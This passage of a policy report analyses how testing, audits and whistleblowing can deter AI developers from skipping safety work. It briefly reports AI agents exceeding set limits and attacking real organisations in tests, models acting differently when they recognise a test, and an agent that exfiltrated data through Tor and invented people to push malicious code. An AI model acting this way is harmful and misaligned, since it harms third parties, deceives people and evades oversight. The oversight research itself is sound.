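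Some experts questioned the companies' motives. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking ability conveniently served as an advertisement for it (*Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"*, 2026). If so, reporting a dangerous ability might do a developer very little harm, or even benefit it. Admitting to a skipped safety check would have no such advantage, so the disclosures of 2026 are weak evidence that developers would admit to one.

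### The gap in California's law

None of these incidents is publicly known to have led to a mandatory report in California. A state official told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had been more cautious in July. They thought the attack might count as deception outside a test designed to provoke it, but doubted that it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. They argue that an authority often needs a report before it can answer such questions, so a company's duty to report should not depend on the answers.

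They would instead require reports of events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures, even if nobody was harmed. Regulators would need power to adjust the definition and to investigate, because companies that volunteer information currently attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to toughen the law, which it once opposed. In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

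### What outsiders can reveal

Third-party information is evidence about a developer that an authority gets from someone else. Danes hid less of their wages than of their self-reported income from the tax authority, largely because employers report wages to it. AI has no equally reliable source, but even an unreliable one could greatly reduce the number of tests evaluators need to run.

Suppose there is a probability *w* that an outsider or employee exposes a cut corner, whether or not evaluators test it. The chance that somebody finds it is then:

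1 − (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p* × *d*)

In the running example, this chance has to reach 0.2 to cancel the $40 million gain. If *w* is 0.1, the required test probability falls from 0.4 to about 0.22, which means 27 tests a year instead of 48. If *w* is 0.2, the developer has no reason to cut the corner even without tests. This possibility of exposure also makes self-reporting more attractive, because it raises the average cost of staying silent.

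Employees are probably the best source of information about skipped safety work, since outsiders rarely see it. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers or violations. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed this group to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are the most likely to know about a skipped test, so the law may cover the most useful witnesses. It leaves out contractors, such as Irregular's staff, and engineers in other departments who come across a problem by chance.

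Having few developers makes whistleblowing harder in another way. If only five people knew about a shortened test, the company could easily guess who had reported it, and an expert who lost that job would have few similar employers to turn to. People familiar with the Meta and German incidents spoke to journalists instead of relying only on official channels. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's emergency office (CalMatters, 2025), but only if they find out about them.

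Victims don't always notice a safety incident. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing for up to three months. Customers may notice when a model gives dangerous answers or behaves strangely, but they can't see whether the developer skipped a check before release.

Cloud providers rent computers to some developers and have records that are difficult to fake. They could confirm that a developer ran large safety tests on the dates it claimed, without reading the results. These checks would expose a missing test more easily than a careless one. Google and some other developers run many of their own computers, so an authority would need to inspect these developers' records directly.

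Independent testers can examine models after release without the developer's permission. If they publish poor results for a model, customers may go elsewhere and evaluators may examine its developer more closely. A model can behave badly despite careful work, so poor results don't prove that the developer cut corners.

Public evaluators can publish similar information. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's disclosure that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during its tests. Xinhua reports that the institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions beyond the limits it had set, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so these results don't show how often the models would misbehave in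 ordinary use.

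## When does more frequent testing fail to make developers safer?

More frequent testing does little for safety if developers can prepare for the exact test, if their riskiest models are never tested, or if the tester depends on the company it tests. Where testing is voluntary, heavier scrutiny can also lead developers to withdraw from it.

### Preparing for the test

The economist Edward Lazear argued in 2006 that police should announce which roads they will watch when patrols are few or fines are low, and keep them secret otherwise. His argument is much like the case for naming a few developers when tests are scarce. Lazear applied the same reasoning to school exams. Pupils who find learning hard will at least study the topics their teacher announces, while abler pupils learn more if the exam could cover anything.

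In the running example, a developer that knows a test is coming would lose an average of $100 million by cutting corners, so it complies. If evaluators announce which 36 of the 120 opportunities they will test, developers comply in those 36 and cut corners in the other 84. A secret lottery for 36 tests does worse, because it deters nobody. But with 48 tests, a secret lottery deters everyone, while announcing the tests in advance leaves 72 cut corners.

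A developer can also prepare for the content of a test, as Volkswagen did. Every new car model had to pass a standard laboratory emissions test before sale, so the company knew in advance what the test involved. Software in about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

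More laboratory tests would have found nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving a few cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties. The prospect of such a large penalty had not deterred the company, presumably because its managers thought they had almost no chance of being caught.

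AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Frequent testing can make tests easier to prepare for, because each one shows the developer what evaluators look for. Suppose evaluators double the test probability from 0.4 to 0.8 by repeating the same automated questions. Developers learn to fix only what those questions cover, and the detection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A developer's average loss from cutting a corner then drops from $40 million (0.4 × 0.5 × $200 million) to $32 million (0.8 × 0.2 × $200 million), which is less than the $40 million it gains.

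Preparing for a safety test does no harm if the test covers everything that matters, because the developer then has to do the safety work to pass. Preparation becomes a problem when the test covers only a small sample of the risks. For example, a developer could train its model to refuse 500 known questions about pathogens but still leave it able to answer similar questions that aren't on the test.

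Evaluators can respond by changing the tests. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added on-road emissions tests, and American regulators warned carmakers to expect tests under unfamiliar conditions. AI evaluators could keep some questions the same to compare models over time and replace the rest. They could also test models after release through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer doesn't know which users are evaluators. Preparing new tests takes longer than repeating old ones, so evaluators would be able to run fewer tests.

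### Models that developers use only internally

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks largely ignored this internal use. Thieves could steal such a model, employees could misuse it, and it could take harmful actions on its own. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so a model can harm outsiders even when no customer is using it. Evaluators who test only releases will miss any model that a developer never releases.

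Suppose each of the six developers in the example also trains two models a year that it never releases. With five risk areas each, these 12 models add 60 possible tests to the existing 120. If evaluators run 48 tests, all on released models, they deter corner-cutting on those 24 models and have no effect on the other 12. Spreading the same 48 tests over all 180 possibilities would lower the test probability to about 0.27 and deter nobody. Raising the probability to 0.4 across all 180 would take 72 tests.

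Heavier testing of releases could make the problem worse, though probably not by much. A developer is more likely to delay a release than to keep the model to itself, because sales usually matter more than avoiding a test. If a developer finishes a model in January and evaluators test it just before its release in June, the developer's staff will already have used it untested for five months.

One remedy is to start testing when a developer first puts a model to serious internal use. But developers change unreleased models often, and evaluators can't test every version, so Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit.

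| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Burden on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, activity logs, monitoring and protection against theft | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can stop a release, and whether the board hears about problems | Slowest | Low |

System audits are especially useful for internal models. If a company controls who can use its unreleased models and records what they do, the same controls protect several versions. But an auditor who finds good controls doesn't know what the models can do, so these audits can't replace tests of the most capable models.

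Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers set up internal audit teams that report directly to the board, as most large listed companies do. Such a team could see confidential material that a developer would hesitate to show outsiders, and could check internal models throughout the year. They acknowledge that the team's independence would be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders, where an auditor who criticises a project may be criticising the person who controls their career.

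### The auditors of Gujarat

Outside auditors can also depend on the companies they examine. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat obtained their pollution audits. This experiment is separate from the one on factory inspections described earlier.

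Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate for false reports. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical plant would have cost the auditor about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

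The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
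- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

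Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

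The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from about 57% to 60%, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, but plants slightly over the limit mostly didn't. This makes sense because the regulator saved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, as in the inspection experiment. Honest audits made detection more likely, but they had little effect where detection had few consequences.

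The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate soon after the engineers checked one of their plants. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

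Even the new audits had a weakness, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. A plant could run its pollution equipment properly just for that day, much as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory tests.

### Who will audit the White House accord?

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House accord in September 2026. It calls for four layers of protection, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check this too, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

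According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor has any agreed standard to check it against.

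Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, points out that the accord doesn't specify who may conduct an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an auditor might assess controls it helped design, or agree to examine so little that a favorable report means almost nothing. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the Gujarat results support her concern.

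| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A lottery | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The company |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | The regulator, but rarely | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | No outside body |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | The accord has no such rule |

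The accord resembles the auditing system that failed in Gujarat. Frontier AI auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did, since they are better known and have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation can work better as a check on auditors in a market with few firms, but note that it failed to keep reporting reliable even in highly concentrated American markets. A board committee can help if its members want to hear bad news, though they also have a duty to the company's shareholders.

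### Independent appointment and grades of audit

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. Fees from developers that opted in would fund the audits. This would copy two important parts of the Gujarat reform, because developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one.

Random assignment is harder with AI because few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier model. A lottery between two qualified auditors gives a developer a good chance of getting the one it prefers. Auditors also need time to learn how a company works, so the clearinghouse might assign an auditor to the same company for two or three years. A long assignment would do less harm if the developer had no say in renewing it.

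Researchers have separately proposed four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want audits to cover whole companies, including their internal use of models. The levels would help customers tell a brief check from a thorough one, which is hard under the accord. But a thorough auditor can still soften its conclusions, so the levels would work best alongside independent appointment of auditors.

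### Should auditors earn more for finding faults?

In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) argue against relying on paying auditors for each fault to make them work harder. In their model, an auditor decides whether to invest in good testing methods, and AI companies see this decision before choosing how safe to be.

Suppose the government pays auditors only for catching unsafe companies. If an auditor invests in good methods, companies behave safely, so the auditor catches no one and earns nothing for the money it spent. It then stops investing. Companies notice and become unsafe again, but the auditor's methods are now too poor to catch them.

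Bova et al. recommend paying all auditors and taking the money back from those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. In their main simulation, good auditing costs one unit more than poor auditing, and the government pays 1.2 units. If companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor, the two payment schemes give these results:

| | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
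| Payment only for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Payment for all, withdrawn after a missed failure | 0.2 | 0 |

Auditors prefer poor methods under the first scheme and good ones under the second. The second scheme works only if the payment exceeds the extra cost of good auditing and somebody discovers what the auditors missed.

This result is theoretical, and it depends on companies being able to judge an auditor's quality. The main simulation had 50 AI companies. The benefits were weaker with about ten, and they might be weaker still with six. But the bonuses in Gujarat followed a similar principle. They rewarded accurate readings, so an auditor could earn as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for exposing a dirty one.

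### How a small public body could check private auditors

A public body can check private auditors by repeating a random sample of their work. The deterrence threshold then applies to auditors as well as developers.

Suppose private auditors test 48 of the 120 opportunities, which is enough to deter all six developers if the auditors are honest. An auditor that writes a favourable report without doing the work saves $2 million. If the public body catches it, the auditor loses its accreditation and $20 million of future business. A spot-check has a 50% chance of exposing a false report. Cheating therefore stops being profitable when the chance of a spot-check reaches 2 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 0.2, so the public body needs to check about ten of the 48 audits a year.

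The arrangement works much less well if developers choose their auditors. A false report might then win the auditor $6 million in repeat business, on top of the $2 million it saves. The threshold rises to 0.8, so the public body has to check 38 or 39 of the 48 audits, which is almost as much work as testing the models itself. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where surprise checks alone would have given auditors only a weak reason to be honest if leniency still brought in customers.

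Spot-checks are also harder for AI than for pollution. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings. In the example, an honest AI auditor misses half of the cut corners, so a second test may find a problem even though the first auditor did nothing wrong. If the public body punished every such miss, honest auditors would leave.

The public body could instead check whether the auditors did what they claimed. Auditors would save the exact version of the model they tested, along with every question and answer. The public body would rerun a random sample of the questions and compare the results. This would expose invented results fairly reliably, but experts would still have to judge whether the auditors asked the right questions. Developers would also have to agree beforehand to let the public body use the same version of the model.

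Over time, the people doing the spot-checks might become too friendly with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues followed the auditors for only two years, and they warn that their results might fade for this reason. A public body could reduce the risk by changing which staff check which auditor and occasionally testing a model from scratch.

### When developers can leave

Where access is voluntary, deterrence is not enough. Joining the testing scheme must also leave a developer at least as well off as staying out. Joining can bring expert advice, customers' trust and better relations with the government, while refusing can bring bad publicity. A developer joins if these advantages are worth at least as much as the profit it gives up:

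value of joining ≥ profit outside the scheme − profit inside it

Suppose the developer in the running example can cut corners without risking a sanction if it stays out. It then gains $40 million at each of its 20 test opportunities, or $800 million a year. If it joins, it faces the usual $200 million sanction each time a test finds a cut corner, and each test also costs it $5 million in staff time and delay. The table assumes that, once it has joined, the developer chooses the most profitable behaviour.

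| Tests a year for all six developers | Test probability | Developer's profit inside the scheme | Value of joining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | $590 million | $210 million |
| 24 | 0.2 | $380 million | $420 million |
| 48 | 0.4 | −$40 million | $840 million |
| 96 | 0.8 | −$80 million | $880 million |

If joining is worth $500 million a year, all six developers accept a scheme with 24 tests, but they keep cutting corners. If evaluators plan 48 tests, all six stay out. No number of tests would deter them from cutting corners, because they would opt out before the chance of being tested was high enough to do so.

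Above that threshold, more tests give developers little extra reason to leave. Going from 48 tests to 96 raises the amount that joining must be worth to them by only $40 million, because they have already given up the profits from cutting corners.

Developers that would do their safety work anyway have much less reason to leave. With 48 tests a year, such a developer loses only $40 million to its eight tests. More frequent testing could therefore drive away the developers that skimp on safety, leaving evaluators to test the ones that need it least.

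There appears to be no published case of a frontier developer leaving a voluntary testing scheme because the tests became too demanding. The UK institute's 17-day loss of access isn't an example, because it followed a request from the White House. The American government seems to limit what it asks for. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 order asked for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the final version an important step. It is unclear whether any of them would have refused the longer period.

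Stricter audits did not lead plants in Gujarat to stop submitting them. About 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit each year, compared with 74% in the first year and 64% in the second under the old system. But audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant that didn't submit one. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found signs that some of the dirtiest plants under the old system avoided submitting audits.

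A developer may also reduce its cooperation without openly withdrawing. It could give evaluators less time, a less capable version of the model or fewer details about its safeguards. Under the White House accord, it could replace a demanding auditor with a more agreeable one. The number of companies taking part would stay the same, so outsiders might not notice.

Governments can make testing easier to accept by setting time limits, protecting trade secrets and letting several evaluators share one period of access. They can also treat honest mistakes leniently, since a developer that expects punishment for every flaw has good reason to avoid testing. These measures mainly help to keep careful developers in testing, because they do little to make up for the profits that other developers would lose if they stopped cutting corners.

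To keep the other developers, governments would have to make refusing expensive. They could buy AI only from developers that accept testing, and encourage large customers to do the same. If joining brought no other advantage, a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales would accept 48 tests a year only if it expected refusal to cost it at least 4.2% of those sales. The true figure would be higher, because losing $1 of sales usually reduces profit by less than $1. A law requiring access would remove the choice for any developer that wanted to keep selling in that country. The White House accord does not legally require access, although Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding.

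## How many evaluators are needed before pre-deployment testing matters?

In the running example, 40 full-time testers can deter all six developers from cutting corners. This assumes that releases arrive evenly through the year and that each test takes as much work as one tester does in ten months. If half of the year's releases come in a single quarter, the number needed rises to 80. If tests take as long as some experts predicted in 2024, it could rise to several hundred. A team of ten would still be useful, because its tests can find dangerous flaws even if they don't deter any developer.

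### Deterring developers and finding hazards

Deterring developers requires a minimum number of tests, but a single test can find a hazard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a dangerous task during a test, this proves it has the ability. This is true even if evaluators run no other test that year. A test that finds nothing proves much less, because a more skilful tester might have found something.

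Suppose that 30% of test opportunities involve a serious flaw that honest safety work missed, and that a test finds half of these flaws. Each test then finds 0.15 such flaws on average.

| Testers | Tests a year | Honest flaws found | Corners cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1.8 | 120 |
| 20 | 24 | 3.6 | 120 |
| 30 | 36 | 5.4 | 120 |
| 40 | 48 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 80 | 96 | 14.4 | 0 |

Going from 10 testers to 30 triples the number of unintentional flaws found but doesn't deter any developers from cutting corners. Adding another ten testers stops all the corner-cutting, although they find only about two more flaws. A government that judged those ten testers by the flaws they found would greatly underestimate their value.

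In practice, evaluators would probably test the most worrying releases first, so a small team would find more flaws than if it chose releases at random. Developers also differ in how much they gain from cutting corners, so some would be deterred by fewer than forty testers, and others might not be deterred even by forty or more.

### From tests to testers

At ten person-months each, 48 tests take 480 person-months, or a year's work for 40 people. The general formula is:

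testers = test opportunities × deterrence threshold × person-months per test ÷ 12

With 120 test opportunities and ten person-months per test, the number of testers needed is 100 times the threshold. The table shows how this number changes with the gain from cutting a corner and the loss from being caught, assuming a test finds half of the problems.

| Gain from cutting a corner | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $200 million | Loss of $400 million | Loss of $600 million |
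|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 40 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| $40 million | 80 | 40 | 20 | 14 |
| $80 million | No number is enough | 80 | 40 | 27 |

A law that raised the loss from $200 million to $400 million would reduce the number of testers needed from 40 to 20. Fiercer competition could have the opposite effect. If the gain from an early launch doubled to $80 million, the team would need 80 testers.

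These figures assume that evaluators spend the whole year testing. Evaluators also design new tests, maintain their computers, train and take holidays. If such work takes up a third of their time, 60 evaluators are needed instead of 40. The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff also do research and test models after release, so it is hard to say how many tests of this depth they could complete.

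Recruiting 40 testers with the right skills at the salary the institute can offer is probably harder than paying them. Even if all 40 earned its £145,000 maximum for staff below senior leadership, they would cost £5.8 million a year, less than a tenth of its budget.

### When releases arrive together

A yearly average can hide long periods with too little testing. If 12 of the 24 releases come in one quarter, they create 60 test opportunities. Forty testers can complete only 12 tests that quarter, so the test probability is 0.2 and developers cut corners at all 60 opportunities. Over the other nine months, the same team can run 36 tests for 60 opportunities, a probability of 0.6, which is more than is needed to deter them. The average for the year is still 0.4.

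Evaluators would need 80 testers to reach 0.4 in the busy quarter, but only 27 for the rest of the year. Employing 80 people all year would be wasteful if their only job were deterrence, though they could spend the quiet months looking for unintentional flaws. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest that public bodies keep spare capacity, or a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies to call on when demand rises. Signing agreements in advance would bring these experts in faster. However, many of the best candidates may work for AI developers, which would limit what they could test.

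The evaluators could also finish some tests after release. In the busy quarter, a lottery would select 24 of the 60 opportunities, and 40 testers would complete 12 of these tests on time, leaving a backlog of 12. In each later quarter, they could run 12 tests but would need only eight for new releases, so they could clear four from the backlog. They would finish the backlog nine months later, just before the next busy quarter. Late tests can deter developers if the penalty is as large as it would be for a discovery before release. But late tests cannot delay the launch, and the public may have been using an unsafe model for most of a year.

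The number of testers needed also depends on how long developers allow for testing. President Trump's June 2026 order asked for a month's access before release. Finishing a test that takes ten person-months in one month requires ten people. With two releases a month, evaluators would run four tests and need all 40 testers. In a month with four releases, they would need 80. The 90 days in the earlier draft of the order would have made a small team more useful by letting it spread the work out.

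Specialisation makes this worse, because a biologist can't easily fill in for a hacker. If the 40 testers divide into five teams of eight, a team with no other work still needs five weeks for a test, so it can't handle two in the same month even if the other four teams are idle.

Developers choose their own release dates, and competition can lead them to release at the same time even if none of them intends to overload the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified a related weakness in a proposed framework that would make the US centre evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up, and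 a developer with something to hide would have an incentive to release its model in the busiest month.

### Fewer thorough tests or more quick ones?

A small team of evaluators can run more tests by spending less time on each. If they halve the effort to five person-months, 40 testers can run 96 tests and the test probability doubles to 0.8, but quicker tests find fewer problems. The average loss from cutting a corner is 0.8 × *d* × $200 million, where *d* is the detection rate, so it offsets the $40 million gain only if *d* is at least 0.25. The quicker tests deter developers better than the thorough ones did if *d* is above 0.25, and deter nobody if it is below.

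| Effort per test | Detection rate | Tests needed | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 person-months | 0.5 | 48 | 40 |
| 5 person-months | 0.35 | 69 | 29 |
| 5 person-months | 0.25 | 96 | 40 |
| 5 person-months | 0.2 | 120 | 50 |
| 1 person-month | 0.1 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last row shows a limit on cheap tests. If a test finds only one problem in ten, a developer that cuts a corner loses an average of $20 million even when evaluators test everything. That is less than the developer gains, so cutting the corner is profitable no matter how many of these tests evaluators run.

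Short checks can still reduce the number of thorough tests needed. Suppose evaluators spend one person-month checking every release in each risk area, which takes ten testers in all. If these checks find a tenth of cut corners independently of the thorough tests, the number of thorough tests needed falls from 48 to 27, and the total number of testers falls from 40 to 33. If the checks find only problems that a thorough test would have found anyway, evaluators need 30 thorough tests and 35 testers in total.

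The right depth also depends on the purpose of the test. Twenty-nine testers running quick tests might deter developers as effectively as 40 running thorough ones, but they would probably miss a subtle flaw that would take an expert three months to find, which may be unacceptable when testing for the most dangerous abilities.

Developers can improve detection without extra staff by giving evaluators more information about their models and safeguards. If this raised the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.6, 40 tests would be enough and the team could shrink to 34 people.

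### What experts estimated in 2024

The ten person-months in the running example are invented. Stein and colleagues collected real estimates by sending a worksheet to specialists in auditing advanced AI, asking how many people and weeks it would take to audit one model or one major update. Eleven replied: three from AI companies, three from regulators' teams, two from universities and three from non-profit organisations. The table gives their estimates for the following one to three years, assuming the risks turned out to be high.

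| Task, for one model | Estimated effort |
|---|---|
| Running standard benchmarks | 1–3 people for a week |
| Provoking unwanted behaviour with simple prompts | 2–5 people for a week |
| Long attempts by experts to draw out dangerous knowledge | 10–100 people for a month |
| Tests of self-replication, deception and similar abilities | 10–100 people for a month |
| Studies of how people interact with the model | 10–100 people for a month |
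| Studies of its effects on society | 10–100 people for a month |
| Judging the evidence | 3–20 people for a month |
| Managing the project | 2–5 people for a month |

Ten person-months is therefore at the bottom of the experts' range for a thorough test. At the top of the range, 48 tests would need 400 testers.

The six largest tasks would together take 45 to 425 person-months per model. Auditing all 24 releases in the running example this thoroughly would require 90 to 850 people, and auditing two-fifths of them would require 36 to 340. These ranges are probably too wide, because the tasks are unlikely to all be as easy as possible or all be as hard as possible.

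Stein and colleagues also compared AI with other American industries. For each industry, they divided the number of government staff who audit it by its revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the US market in advanced AI at the time.

| What the regulator audits | Staff who audit | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | About 1,800 | 600–900 |
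| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | About 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | About 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They described their figures as "initial, rough approximations", and some are rougher than others. The nuclear estimate scales about 40 people up to as many as 2,000 because it compares them with the nuclear cybersecurity market, which the paper puts at only $360 million a year. Comparing the same staff with the nuclear power industry's revenue would have given a far smaller number.

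Revenue is also a poor guide to how much testing AI needs, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If the industry's revenue quadrupled, the estimate based on aircraft safety would rise to between 2,400 and 3,600 people, even if the same companies released the same number of models.

The comparison is more convincing about the kind of staff needed. American regulators tend to inspect an industry themselves, instead of leaving the work to private auditors, when it could do great harm and a few companies dominate it, and they need more people to do so. Technical specialists make up 70–90% of the relevant staff in aircraft safety and medical devices, so an AI regulator that mostly employed lawyers would be unlike these agencies.

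All these figures date from the first half of 2024, and Stein and colleagues warned at the time that the field was changing fast. Their estimate of hundreds of employees is for auditing advanced AI models in general, while evaluators who only want to deter corner-cutting can test a random sample. This explains part of the gap between their estimate and the 40 testers in the running example, and the assumed length of a test explains most of the rest.

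### How much work can software save?

Automation could greatly reduce these numbers, but it is unclear how much it has. In the 2024 estimates, a standard benchmark took at most three person-weeks and a thorough expert test took at least ten person-months, so tests that software can run entirely take less than a tenth as much labor. But standard questions are also the easiest for developers to prepare for.

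Software helps most with repetition. In one exercise in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran AI agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. People could not have made that many attempts in the same time, but somebody still has to work out what the agents did. The institute has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, pick out what deserves a closer look and check their interpretation against the record. It had also published parts of its own testing software in June, which could save smaller evaluators from building everything themselves.

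The total saving depends on how much work the software leaves for people. If attacking the model takes six of the ten person-months, and designing the test and interpreting the results take the other four, then software that does 90% of the attacking reduces a test to 4.6 person-months and the team from 40 people to 19. Automating the rest of the attacking would save only three more people, because designing and interpreting 48 tests takes 16.

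Developers use the same technology to work faster. If automation also let them release twice as many models, evaluators would have 240 test opportunities and need 37 testers, almost as many as before. More capable models may also take longer to test, because they can attempt longer tasks and behave unexpectedly in more ways.

### How widespread corner-cutting can sustain itself

The calculations so far assume that a test takes the same effort whatever it finds. In practice, evaluators who find a problem also have to confirm it, answer the developer's objections and test the repaired model. If many developers cut corners at once, this extra work leaves less time for new tests.

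Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, and Beau Kilmer modelled this kind of problem in 2009, assuming that the authorities can punish only a limited number of offences. When offences are common, each offender is unlikely to be punished, so offences stay common. But if they become rare, the authorities can punish almost all of them, which keeps them rare. The same police force can sustain either situation, and a temporary effort may be enough to move a place from one to the other.

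AI evaluators could face the same problem. Suppose that when a test finds a cut corner, following up takes another ten person-months. Since a test finds a cut corner half the time, testing a developer that cuts corners takes an average of 15 person-months instead of ten.

| Developers cutting corners | Tests that 40 testers can complete | Test probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 0.4 |
| One | 44 | 0.37 |
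| All six | 32 | 0.27 |

If all six developers comply, 40 testers are just enough to keep them complying. But if one developer starts cutting corners, perhaps because it is short of money, the test probability for all six falls to 0.37. That is below the threshold, so the other five start cutting corners too. The probability then falls to 0.27, and none of the six has a reason to stop cutting corners.

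To restore compliance, evaluators would need 60 testers, enough to run 48 tests and follow up every problem they found. Once developers complied again, 40 would be enough. Preventing the slide would take only 4 testers beyond those 40, rather than 20, because 44 testers could keep the probability at 0.4 even while one developer cut every corner.

Kleiman and Kilmer recommended warning offenders and then concentrating punishment on a few of them at a time. Naming a few developers for heavier testing works in much the same way. Forty testers can credibly threaten four named developers because they have enough time to follow through even if all four keep cutting corners. Once the four comply, the follow-up work disappears and the evaluators can name a fifth.

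The evidence for this approach outside the model is mixed. Kleiman admired a probation programme in Hawaii that warned offenders and then jailed them briefly after every violation. An early randomised trial found far fewer new arrests among participants, but a later trial in four other places found no clear improvement. AI evaluators might avoid the problem by giving follow-up work to a separate team, so that a rush of violations wouldn't reduce the number of new tests.

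### The UK institute's testing pause

Evaluators can also lose capacity suddenly. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent assigned to solve a cybersecurity challenge had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had invented people to press for the code's approval. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ended all the test runs within an hour, stopped related evaluations and switched off internal access to the most capable models.

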